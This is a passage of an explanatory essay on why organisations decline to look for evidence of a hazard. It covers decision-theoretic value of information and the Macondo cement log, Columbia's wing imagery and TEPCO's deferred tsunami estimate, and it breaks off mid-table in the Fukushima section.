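# How hierarchical organisations decline to gather information about a hazard, and why

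## What it means to decline to look, and when declining is reasonable

Organisations that run hazardous or complicated systems often get the chance to learn more about a possible problem, such as when an engineer asks for a measurement or an outsider offers to inspect. Sometimes they decline, and if an accident follows, investigators usually find the point at which they did. These decisions are hard to judge because no organisation can run every proposed test, and many of the tests that were never run would have found nothing.

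An organisation declines to look when it decides, or has a standing rule, not to obtain available information about a possible hazard. Information is available when the means of getting it are at hand, such as an instrument and people on site who can use it. A hazard is possible when nobody in the organisation yet knows whether it is real. A company that knows its valve leaks is ignoring a danger if it sells the valve anyway, and hiding one if it tells its regulator that the valve doesn't leak. Neither counts as declining to look, because the company already has the information.

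The blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, which destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven people, contains examples of misreading evidence, hiding it and declining to look for it. That evening the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry, recounts that it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch and that the crew accepted a harmless explanation. They had looked but misread the result. At the later trial, BP alleged something closer to hiding. The U.S. District Court (2014) records BP's claim that Halliburton, which supplied the cement, had test results pointing to unstable cement and did not share them. But Fred Bartlit, the National Commission's chief counsel, concluded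 in his 2011 report that Halliburton had failed to review its results properly, which is much nearer to declining to look. Which label fits depends on what particular people knew, and outsiders often cannot establish that.

### The forms it takes

A flat "no" is only one way of declining. The main forms are these:

- Refusing a measurement. In 2003 managers did not obtain the pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's wing that engineers wanted.
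- Making the measurement conditional on a rule. BP planned to check the cement at Macondo only if fluid went missing while the crew pumped it.
- Stopping a study, as the Post Office in Britain did when it cut short an independent review of its Horizon software.
- Replacing a study with a slower one. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the plant's owner sent a tsunami estimate away for further study.
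- Leaving collected data unanalysed. Macondo's live readings went to shore, where, a committee of the National Academies found, equipment recorded them and nobody monitored them.
- Refusing or narrowing outside inspection, meaning examination by people who do not answer to the managers responsible. Halliburton did this after the blowout, when it refused the chief counsel's team further interviews with its laboratory staff, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*.

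Further study is the hardest of these to classify, because it is often the right response to a doubtful number. The classification depends largely on whether anyone takes precautions while the study runs.

An organisation can also decline to look by not answering a question. Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, learned second-hand that BP would use only six centralizers (devices that hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole, so that cement flows evenly around it). His computer model had assumed more. He emailed BP to ask whether he should rerun the model, and the chief counsel found that nobody responded.

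### Why rank matters

Someone working alone can check their own doubts. In a hierarchy, the person with the doubt usually lacks the authority to order a check. An engineer who wants a test cannot order it, because someone else controls the time and money it would use. The manager who can order it was not there when the odd reading appeared and hears only a summary.

A summary can omit doubts without anybody lying. At 5:45 on the morning after the cement job, Nathaniel Chaisson, a Halliburton engineer on the rig, wrote that the job "went well". He later told investigators that it had been successful "on the surface", but that he could not be sure the cement had sealed anything at the bottom of the well. BP's team had the first message in front of them when they decided that morning what to do next.

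Contractors have an extra reason to keep quiet. A technician from Weatherford, the firm that supplied the centralizers, called his supervisor because he was worried about BP's change of plan. The supervisor told him to defer to the company man, the well owner's representative on the rig: "Third party, we do what the company man requests." As far as the chief counsel could establish, nobody at Weatherford told BP about the technician's concern.

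### What a test is worth

Declining to look is not always a mistake. In decision theory, a standard measure of a test's worth is the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning a fact before acting, compared with acting without it.

Suppose that a hazard is present with probability h. If it is present and nobody deals with it, it will cause a loss L. The organisation can remove it beforehand at a cost R. Without a test, the manager has two options: pay R to be safe, or do nothing and carry an expected loss of hL. A sensible manager takes the cheaper, so the expected cost is min(hL, R). Now add a perfect test. With probability 1 − h it finds nothing, and the manager spends nothing. With probability h it finds the hazard, and the manager pays for the remedy or accepts the loss, again whichever is cheaper. The expected cost is h·min(R, L). The test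 is worth the difference, before subtracting its own price:

value of the test = min(hL, R) − h·min(R, L)

With a loss of 1,000 and a remedy that costs 50, the numbers come out as follows.

| Probability of the hazard | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
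| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The test's value rises with the probability of the hazard up to 0.05, where repairing without testing costs the same as doing nothing, and then falls. When a hazard is quite likely, the manager should fix it anyway, and the test only saves the occasional unnecessary repair. If no remedy is cheaper than the loss, the two terms of the formula are equal and the test is worth nothing, however frightening the hazard. A result that arrives after the last chance to act is also worth nothing, because it cannot change what anyone does.

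A poor test can also be worthless. Suppose the probability of the hazard is again 0.01, and a test catches it only half the time and raises a false alarm in one sound system out of ten. Acting on its alarms would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 950, or 4.75, on average, but would waste 0.99 × 0.1 × 50, or 4.95, on unnecessary repairs. The manager would do better to ignore the result, and so has no reason to buy the test, although a perfect one would be worth 9.5.

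A manager can sensibly refuse a test if the hazard is very unlikely, the test is uninformative, or nothing could be done about the result. L should also count losses to everyone, because a firm that would bear only part of them, or that would become liable by knowing, may gain from a refusal that is bad for everyone else. But the manager supplies the inputs to the calculation. If the perfect test costs 1, it is worth buying when the probability of the hazard exceeds about one in 950. Two managers can therefore both do the sum correctly and still disagree, with one refusing the test because he puts the probability at one in 10,000 and the other agreeing to it because he puts it at one in 100.

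Even modest doubt about the estimate can justify the test. Someone who is 90% confident in the lower figure but gives the higher one a 10% chance should use the weighted average, about 0.0011, which makes the test just worth its price. Anyone assessing a refusal should therefore look mostly at the belief behind it and whether that belief had been checked.

### The cement log at Macondo

After drilling a well, a crew lowers a string of steel pipe called casing into the hole and pumps cement down the pipe and up into the gap around it, to keep oil and gas out. At Macondo the cement was more than 18,000 feet below sea level, where nobody could see it. A crew can check the cement with a cement bond log, in which a tool inside the pipe sends out sound and records how the steel responds. The response varies with the amount and quality of cement behind the steel, which the National Commission compares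 to the difference between a muffled bell and a free-swinging one.

BP had ordered a log, and a team from Schlumberger, another contractor, flew to the rig with the equipment on 18 and 19 April. BP's engineers had decided on 15 April when they would use it, using a decision tree that depended on one question: "Losses while cementing long string?" The team would run the log only if fluid escaped into the rock during the cement job and a calculation then put the top of the cement too low. The crew saw "full returns", meaning that as much fluid came back up the well as went down. On the 7:30 call on 20 April, John Guide, BP's wells team leader, asked whether they should run the log, and no one said they should. The Schlumberger team left by helicopter at about 11:15, and the well blew out that night.

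The rule was weak because it tracked only one danger. BP's engineers were worried about losing cement into fragile rock, and full returns showed that this had not happened. But full returns showed little or nothing about where the cement had ended up, whether mud had cut channels through it or contaminated it, or whether the nitrogen foam mixed into it had stayed stable. The chief counsel pointed out that BP's own technical guidance did not count full returns as a sign of a good seal.

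Guide's question on the call also shows why the burden of proof matters, that is, whether engineers must show that a system is unsafe or managers must show that it is safe. He asked if anyone saw a reason to test, so silence meant going ahead without the log. If he had asked someone to show that the cement was in place, the same silence would have kept the Schlumberger team on the rig. It was also unclear whose job it was to speak. BP's lead investigator later said that BP had relied on Halliburton for advice on whether to run the log, the Oil & Gas Journal reported in *BP's investigation finds series of failures in Macondo blowout*. Gagliano testified that he would have recommended one, given the small number of centralizers, but that he "was never asked".

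The chief counsel estimated that skipping the log saved about $128,000 in logging services and about eight hours of rig time. Greg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, estimated 10 to 12 hours and about $400,000 more for Schlumberger's time, while Schlumberger's own estimate was under $200,000 in all. Even at the highest total, about $528,000, the log would pay for itself if it had better than roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of averting a loss of only $1 billion. The chance of averting the loss is smaller than the chance of bad cement, because the log also had to catch the fault and the later safeguards had to fail. BP still had a pressure test to come, which is a fair argument for skipping an earlier check, but that argument relies heavily on people reading the later test correctly.

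BP's team believed the cement was probably sound, but the chief counsel found no sign that it had ever added up the risks it had accepted one at a time, among them the six centralizers and the unusually small volume of cement. In an email of 16 April, Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, agreed with Guide that using six centralizers was an acceptable risk, writing "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". He added that he would rather have to "squeeze" (pump in repair cement) than get the pipe stuck. That reasoning holds only if somebody then finds out whether the well needs a squeeze. BP accepted a higher chance of bad cement partly because bad cement can be repaired, and then skipped the most direct way of detecting it.

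Investigators disagreed about how unusual it was to skip the log. The National Academies committee noted that federal rules left the log to the operator's discretion when no fluid was lost. The chief counsel thought most operators would not have run one at that stage, but BP should have, because the cement job was delicate and BP's plan for closing up the well would for a time leave that cement as the only barrier to oil and gas inside it. The U.S. District Court also accepted that operators do not always run a log, but it was harsher on BP. It found that BP's own internal best practices called for one and that the decision was "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money". On either account, common practice is a weak defence, because most wells did not combine so many known risks.

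All of these judgments were made after the blowout, so they are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by an outcome that the decision-makers did not know. Eight weeks after the blowout, members of Congress (2010) wrote to BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, and quoted an independent expert who called the decision "horribly negligent". The court tried to guard against the bias by asking what a prudent operator would have done "knowing what BP knew at the time", but part of its evidence was a BP engineer's recollection, given to investigators after the accident, that he had expected a bad cement job. Documents from before the blowout on 20 April are a better guide. In an internal review circulated that month, BP staff had already foreseen that the cement might need to be checked with a bond log and repaired, and they listed this among the reasons against the casing design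 that BP went on to choose. The review appears in the federal investigation report on the website of BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator.

It is less certain than the court's ruling suggests that the log would have prevented the disaster. The U.S. District Court found that most of the cement had escaped through a break in the casing, so a log would have shown the top of the cement in the wrong place and BP could have attempted a repair. The chief counsel thought that most of the cement had probably reached its intended position. If so, its top might have looked normal, and the log would have helped only if it revealed another fault, such as a channel. The National Academies committee considered a split in the casing unlikely and thought the leak most likely came through weak cement inside the bottom section of the pipe, deeper than a log could reach.

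## Columbia, 2003: pictures of the shuttle's wing that managers did not obtain

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its crew of seven. The main record of the accident is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reproduces many of the emails, logs and meeting transcripts from the flight. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Board concluded that the foam broke the heat protection on the wing's front edge, and that hot air entered the breach on the way down and melted the aluminium structure inside.

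Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, saw the strike on film the day after launch. They could not tell whether it had damaged the wing, and they asked three times for the US military to photograph it in orbit. Managers stopped the effort on 22 January, ten days before the accident.

### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and the foam kept ice from building up on the outside, where it could break off and hit the shuttle. NASA's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Designers therefore required the tiles and wing panels to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US cent dropped one foot.

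On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, the tank shed debris in breach of the specification, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. But Columbia landed safely, as did later shuttles that returned with an average of 143 dents each. With each landing, engineers and managers worried less that foam would endanger the crew and came to see it as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work to finish before the next flight. The Board called this the normalisation of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for the way repeated departures from a design come to seem acceptable.

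If managers logged a problem as an in-flight anomaly, NASA had to solve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. The largest pieces of foam to break off came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand that covered one of the fittings joining the shuttle to its fuel tank. When a 19-by-12-inch piece came off in 1983, NASA logged an anomaly, then closed it once workers had repaired the shuttle's tiles. The closing documents did not mention any fix to the foam.

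In 1992 an even larger piece came off. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an accepted risk, while another closed its own by saying the foam was not a safety issue. Over the years managers used these two claims almost interchangeably, although an accepted risk is still a risk. By 1993 NASA was describing foam strikes in its paperwork as "in family", meaning within its experience. After a shuttle came back from a 1997 flight with 308 hits, engineers worked on the foam over nine more flights, and NASA closed the anomaly when shedding had only returned to its usual level.

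The last warning came on 7 October 2002, on shuttle flight STS-112. Delays pushed Columbia's final flight, STS-107, behind STS-112 and STS-113. A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp fell off and gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that considered the recommendation, and Linda Ham, who would lead the management team for Columbia's flight, attended. The managers instead gave the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy, which did not hold up the next launch. It was the first known loss from the bipod ramp that NASA did not log as an anomaly. The answer was due on 5 December, after the planned launch of STS-113, and the deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

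NASA referred the foam loss for further study and flew two missions with an unchanged tank while the study was under way. At the review before STS-113, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the design had changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. The Board later counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about one flight in ten. NASA had missed two of the seven until the Board told it to review its old film.

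### The pressure of the launch schedule

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA's leaders feared losing support from the White House and Congress if they missed the date. To meet it, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and the programme's managers thought the launch was more likely to happen between 19 March and 19 April.

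Treating foam loss as a serious hazard would have taken time from the launch schedule at two points. If NASA had logged the STS-112 loss as an anomaly, it would have had to resolve the problem before launching STS-113, which had to fly by early December to bring a station crew home within the 180-day limit on their stay. If managers had decided that the strike on Columbia was dangerous, they would have had to delay STS-114, planned for 1 March. Ham was also responsible for preparing that flight. On 21 January, five days into Columbia's mission, she reread the argument that managers had accepted in October for flying with foam losses and emailed Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the argument there.

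Senior NASA managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence favoured the workforce. It concluded that the commitment to the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch. It was more cautious about the foam strikes on STS-112 and Columbia, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them. Its account of the flight quotes no manager who gave the date as a reason to refuse pictures. The schedule's effect was clearest in Ham's enquiries about foam. Most were about whether NASA had a good enough argument to launch the next shuttle, and few were about the state of the wing already in orbit.

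### The three requests

NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike at 9:30 a.m. on 17 January. One camera had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing, so none of them had a clear view of it. The analysts had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, to obtain military pictures. Hale held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request them. He agreed to look into it, but he did not call the military until 22 January.

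Meanwhile, engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, formed a Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and a manager in charge, but it never did. It therefore had a deadline of 24 January and nobody in the mission's management to direct its work or take up its requests. On 20 January its members agreed that they needed pictures.

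The team's concern led to two requests the next day. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance whose employees were on the team, phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Austin called a military liaison office, but stressed that he was only gathering information. Later that day the team asked Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chairman, to pursue the matter. He emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate, to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He warned that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to horrible, with no way to narrow the range.

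Rocha emailed his request through his own department because the mission's managers had taken little part in his team's work. During a flight, a request was supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers supported the flight, to Ham's Mission Management Team, and then to the flight controller who dealt with the military. Managers later said they had seen his request as something engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed.

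On the morning of 22 January Hale finally called a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who was not the designated contact. US Strategic Command began working out which telescopes and other equipment it could use. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, a senior official in mission operations, to make the request formal, and Engelauf started on it. Then Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done.

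Ham tried to find out who wanted the pictures and whether there was a "requirement" for them. She asked four people: Engelauf; Ralph Roe, who ran the shuttle's vehicle engineering office; Loren Shriver of United Space Alliance; and David Moyer, the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room. All four said that they had not asked for pictures, knew of no official request and could not name a requirement. At 8:30 NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request, telling the military that NASA had found resources of its own. The cancellation came less than 90 minutes after the call to the military. The Board had to piece together the order of events and called its version likely.

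Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, although it was analysing the strike. She later said that she had not known its members wanted pictures. The people she did ask may all have answered honestly, because nobody had sent a request through the proper channel. But she had asked them about procedure, so she could not learn from their answers whether pictures would be useful. Notes from that day record Ham saying that NASA had dropped the matter because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning Columbia so that the cameras could photograph its wing would interrupt the crew's experiments.

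Just before noon, Shack told Rocha that Roe's office was not requesting outside help. The team took this as a refusal, but Ham had been reacting to the calls by Hale and Austin. As far as the Board could tell, no manager with authority over the flight ever considered the team's own request on its merits.

### A requirement that nobody could define

United Space Alliance told the team's other leader, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not point to a rule that made it mandatory. The team had considered putting a slide about pictures into its presentation to managers, but dropped it.

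The Board found that managers required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, reversing NASA's usual practice of requiring proof that a flight was safe. As a result, the team had to show that the damage was bad before managers would get pictures of it, but it needed the pictures to show how bad the damage was. If managers had required proof of safety, large uncertainties in the analysis would have been a reason to get the pictures.

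Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to pursue pictures through her own office. Rocha declined because he believed the programme's managers would still have to agree and that he could not persuade them without definite data.

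Apart from the three requests, the Board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

| Date | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha emailed an engineering manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing | Nobody answered |
| 21 January | Managers discussed the crew's film of the tank separating from the shuttle | Nobody asked astronaut David Brown to send the rest of it |
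| 21 January | Headquarters staff discussed pictures with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency | Nobody followed it up |
| 22 January | Hale set the military's planning in motion | Ham stopped it |
| 22 January | Mike Card, a headquarters safety manager, raised pictures with Mark Erminger, a safety official at Johnson | Erminger had heard that the strike was "in family" and did nothing |
| 22 January | Card raised them with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official | O'Connor deferred to the shuttle's managers |
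| 23 January | Conte took Rocha's concern to flight director LeRoy Cain | Cain checked with Engelauf and called it "a dead issue" |
| 29 January | Card discussed a military offer of pictures with William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight | Readdy accepted on a low-priority basis, and nobody took any |

These opportunities were not equally valuable. Brown's film might have shown where foam was missing from the tank, but it could not have shown the wing. The offer of 29 January came only three days before the scheduled landing. Card's two conversations on 22 January are more troubling, because safety officials could have helped the engineers bypass the programme's managers. One official relied on the old classification of foam strikes, and the other left the decision to the people whose judgement he was supposed to check.

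### What the engineers used instead of pictures

Without pictures, the team had to calculate the damage. Boeing had a formula called Crater, which estimated how deeply a projectile would penetrate the shuttle's tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, and ρ_P is its density. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 came from fitting the formula to experiments, so there was no good reason to trust it for impacts very different from those tested.

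The experiments had used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches against single tiles. During the flight, the team thought the foam that hit Columbia might be 640 times that size. The Board later estimated it at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times. No one had tested larger objects because no one believed they could hit the shuttle. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts at the old office.

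Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which suggested that the foam could have exposed the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tile's stronger bottom layer. Both points were true, but neither showed that the formula would also overstate the damage from an object hundreds of times larger. If Crater was unreliable at that size, neither its result nor its past overestimates could establish whether there was a hole.

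The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tough, heat-resistant composite. The team had a similar formula for this material, based on tests in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. The formula predicted penetration at any angle above 15 degrees. Of the 15 possible strikes the engineers worked out, only one hit the front edge, at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam is lighter than ice, judged that it would not get through at that angle, and turned to the tiles. Some members were uncomfortable with this step, but nobody analysed the edge any further, and the foam had broken through there.

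On 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room, and stressed how much it did not know, including where the foam had hit. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later McCormack gave Ham's team a spoken summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said the analysis showed no burn-through, and Ham concluded that Columbia would need some new tiles after landing. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the official minutes omitted the foam.

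The team concluded that its analysis, though limited, did not show a safety problem, so managers were not overruling engineers who insisted that Columbia was in danger. Rocha wrote on 26 January that the last case the team had studied was not a safety issue either, and the next day a group of engineers at Johnson agreed when their manager asked them directly. Most of them still wanted pictures. The engineers' conclusion counts in the managers' favour, but only to a degree, because the managers accepted it after refusing the pictures that the engineers had wanted as evidence.

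### Testing the managers' beliefs

Managers gave or implied three reasons for not obtaining pictures: foam could not endanger the flight, the pictures would be too poor to help, and nothing could be done about damage anyway. Any one of these, if true, would have made the pictures nearly useless. The decision should therefore be judged by how well managers had checked each belief by 22 January.

Managers believed that foam could not endanger the flight because many earlier flights had landed safely. But few of those flights had involved a piece this large, and NASA then knew of only four earlier foam losses from the bipod ramp. If one such loss in four destroyed a shuttle, there would still be about a 32% chance of getting through four without a disaster, so this record could not rule out even a very high risk.

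A 1988 flight had also provided contrary evidence. Debris from a booster rocket hit Atlantis, and the crew inspected the underside with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The commander later said it looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile. By luck, the tile had covered a thick aluminium plate. The commander told the Board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

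About an hour after the cancellation, Ham emailed Austin and Roe to ask whether they could say that foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Austin replied that afternoon with an email that began "NO" and listed the wing's carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, acknowledged that a large enough piece could cause a hole to burn through the skin at 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside, although he expected only a shallow gouge this time. He was not an expert on the carbon panels. On the day they cancelled the pictures, when the military was still available to take them, managers therefore had written warnings that foam could be fatal. After the accident the Board had foam fired at wing panels, and the damage ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation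 Board Findings*.

**Managers expected the pictures to be too poor.** They recalled that earlier images had been disappointing and pointed out that they would be looking for very small areas of damage. The Board found no sign that anyone had asked the military how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Nobody in the chain of command for the flight had the security clearance needed to know what the equipment could do. Hale had clearance, but Ham had stopped his approach to the military.

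The belief had some basis. In 1988 the Atlantis crew sent their video to the ground during the flight, and engineers were still surprised by the damage when the shuttle landed. But if pictures of Columbia's wing had been poor, astronauts could have gone outside to look. The inner part of the wing's edge was out of sight from the cabin, and Columbia was not carrying a robotic arm, but NASA engineers concluded after the accident that a spacewalk to inspect it would have been easy.

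At a meeting on 21 January, Ham expressed the belief that nothing could be done, and Schomburg told Rocha much the same two days later. The belief had some support, because the team found no other path home that would have greatly reduced the heating near the strike. But during the flight, managers did not ask anyone to study a repair or a rescue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to do so afterwards.

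Under the repair plan, astronauts would have filled a hole in the wing with tools and scraps of titanium from the cabin, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze. The crew would then have tried to descend low enough to bail out. NASA rated the plan "high risk", and it assumed a hole only 6 inches across, much smaller than the largest one in the Board's tests.

The rescue plan was better. Atlantis was already being prepared for its March launch, and with three shifts working around the clock it could have been ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew, if they rested and moved little, could have lasted until the morning of 15 February, when they would have run out of the lithium hydroxide that removed carbon dioxide from the air. Atlantis would have flown with four astronauts, met Columbia in orbit, and brought all eleven people home after Columbia's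 crew crossed over in spacesuits. Weather records show that Atlantis could have launched on those days.

The Board called this plan challenging but feasible. The plan assumed that preparation and countdown would go perfectly, and that NASA would launch Atlantis with the foam problem that had just damaged Columbia. It also assumed that managers would decide quickly, requesting pictures by 18 January and, when those proved inconclusive, ordering a spacewalk that would find the damage on 20 January.

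Given that timetable, the most important delay looks like the five days that Page's request of 17 January spent with Hale before it reached the military, because that request had the best chance of saving the crew. The Board tied a rescue to knowing about catastrophic damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight, which was the day Ham cancelled the request. Pictures taken afterwards might still have helped, but every day lost would have narrowed the five-day rescue window, because Atlantis would have been ready later and Columbia's crew would have used up more of their supplies. This does not make the cancellation reasonable. Ham did not know the timetable, since nobody had worked it out, and she treated as settled a question that took engineers a serious study to answer.

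### Whether NASA already had enough information

The Board found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine what the foam had done to both the tiles and the carbon panels, despite the lack of good pictures (finding F3.4-6, in Spaceflight Now's compilation). If so, NASA could have discovered the danger without the military's help.

The finding is hard to reconcile with some of the Board's others, which were that the lack of good cameras had hampered the assessment, that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate, and that damage to the carbon panels was hard to predict by analysis. The most plausible way to reconcile them is to separate the facts about the strike from the means of interpreting them. Within days the engineers had good estimates of the foam's size, speed and origin, and they knew that it might have hit the wing's front edge, but they lacked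 a reliable way to estimate the damage from this information. Firing a similar piece of foam at a spare wing panel might have provided one, as the Board's own tests did later, though it is uncertain whether NASA could have arranged that in time for a rescue.

If the finding is right, the missing pictures were only part of the failure, and NASA also did too little with the information it had. But pictures or a spacewalk would have been valuable because the analysis was so weak, and an astronaut could have seen a large hole in the wing without relying on Crater.

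### Inspection after 2003

The Board recommended that NASA change its agreement with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency to make taking pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. Engineers would then no longer have to find a manager willing to request them. The Board also wanted every crew to inspect the heat protection early in the flight, and wanted NASA to develop ways of repairing it so that a crew could respond to any damage it found. It recommended that managers do training exercises on emergencies in orbit with many unknowns.

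When shuttles returned to flight in July 2005, they carried a boom that extended the robotic arm, and crews used its cameras and laser sensors to scan the wings. On flights to the space station, the shuttle also turned a slow somersault as it approached, while the station's crew photographed its underside.

In August 2007, during STS-118, this routine revealed a gouge about 3.5 inches long in Endeavour's tiles, made by debris from the tank and deep enough to expose the felt beneath. The crew examined it with the boom, and engineers on the ground used the measurements to model the heating and to test copies of the damaged tile in hot gas. Managers decided against a repair because the tests indicated that the crew could return safely and a spacewalk under the shuttle carried its own risks. Endeavour landed safely on 21 August. Like Ham's team in 2003, the managers had concluded that the damage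 could wait until after landing, but they based their decision on measurements of the damage.

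## Fukushima, 2008–2011: a tsunami estimate sent away for further study

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Seawater flooded the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 and knocked out their power supplies, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received a calculation in which a tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground around those four reactors was 10 metres high. TEPCO sent the assumptions behind the calculation to a professional society for further study, and the study was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

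Unlike NASA's managers, who had turned down a measurement, TEPCO's executives asked for more research, but this can also postpone knowledge and action. During the research, the organisation usually keeps using its old figure, which nobody has to defend, and the new figure has no practical effect until experts agree on it. If they are unlikely to agree, or if their answer would not change what has to be built, the delay achieves little.

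Much of what TEPCO's staff knew came out in court. The fullest account is the Tokyo High Court's judgment of 6 June 2025 in a suit by TEPCO shareholders. Courts of Japan publishes the judgment with codes in place of most names.

### The government's assessment of 2002

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the Pacific coast. Its scientists studied a strip of seabed beside the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. They counted three "tsunami earthquakes" there in 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896), a type that raises a much bigger tsunami than its shaking would suggest. None was known to have started off Fukushima, but the plate boundary had a similar shape all along the strip, so the scientists concluded that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere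 in it.

They treated these earthquakes as random events with a constant average rate. Three in 400 years is an average of 30 × 3/400, or 0.225, in any 30 years, so the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20%. They put the chance at about 6% for a particular stretch about 200 kilometres long, such as the one off Fukushima.

The assessment rested on only three earthquakes, and the scientists were unsure where two of them had started. Disaster-planning officials in the Cabinet Office wanted to hold it back because they doubted it could justify heavy spending on defences, but they settled for a warning in the preface about the limited data. In 2003 the headquarters itself graded the reliability of the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

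TEPCO was using a different method, published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in February 2002, which assumed no earthquake source beside the trench off Fukushima. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO raised its design water level under that method to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, from 3.1 metres when it ordered the first reactor in 1966.

On 5 August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that the new assessment implied. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the two sides agreed that he would first ask one of the scientists how the headquarters had reached its view. He then told NISA that TEPCO would deal with the assessment in a longer research project on tsunami probabilities, and NISA did not object. By proposing this project, TEPCO declined to do the calculation. It did not order the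 calculation until January 2008, and it had the result by March.

### How the engineers reached 15.7 metres

TEPCO ordered the calculation because NISA had told plant operators in 2006 to recheck their reactors against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they could not leave out the 2002 assessment, partly because a seismologist who strongly supported it would be reviewing their work.

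A TEPCO subsidiary took the model of the 1896 earthquake, for which the data were relatively good, and moved it south along the trench to the sea off Fukushima. It then calculated how high the water would rise at the plant under the worst conditions for the plant.

| Part of the site | Height of the ground | Height of the water | Depth of flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| North end | 13 m | 13.7 m | 0.7 m |
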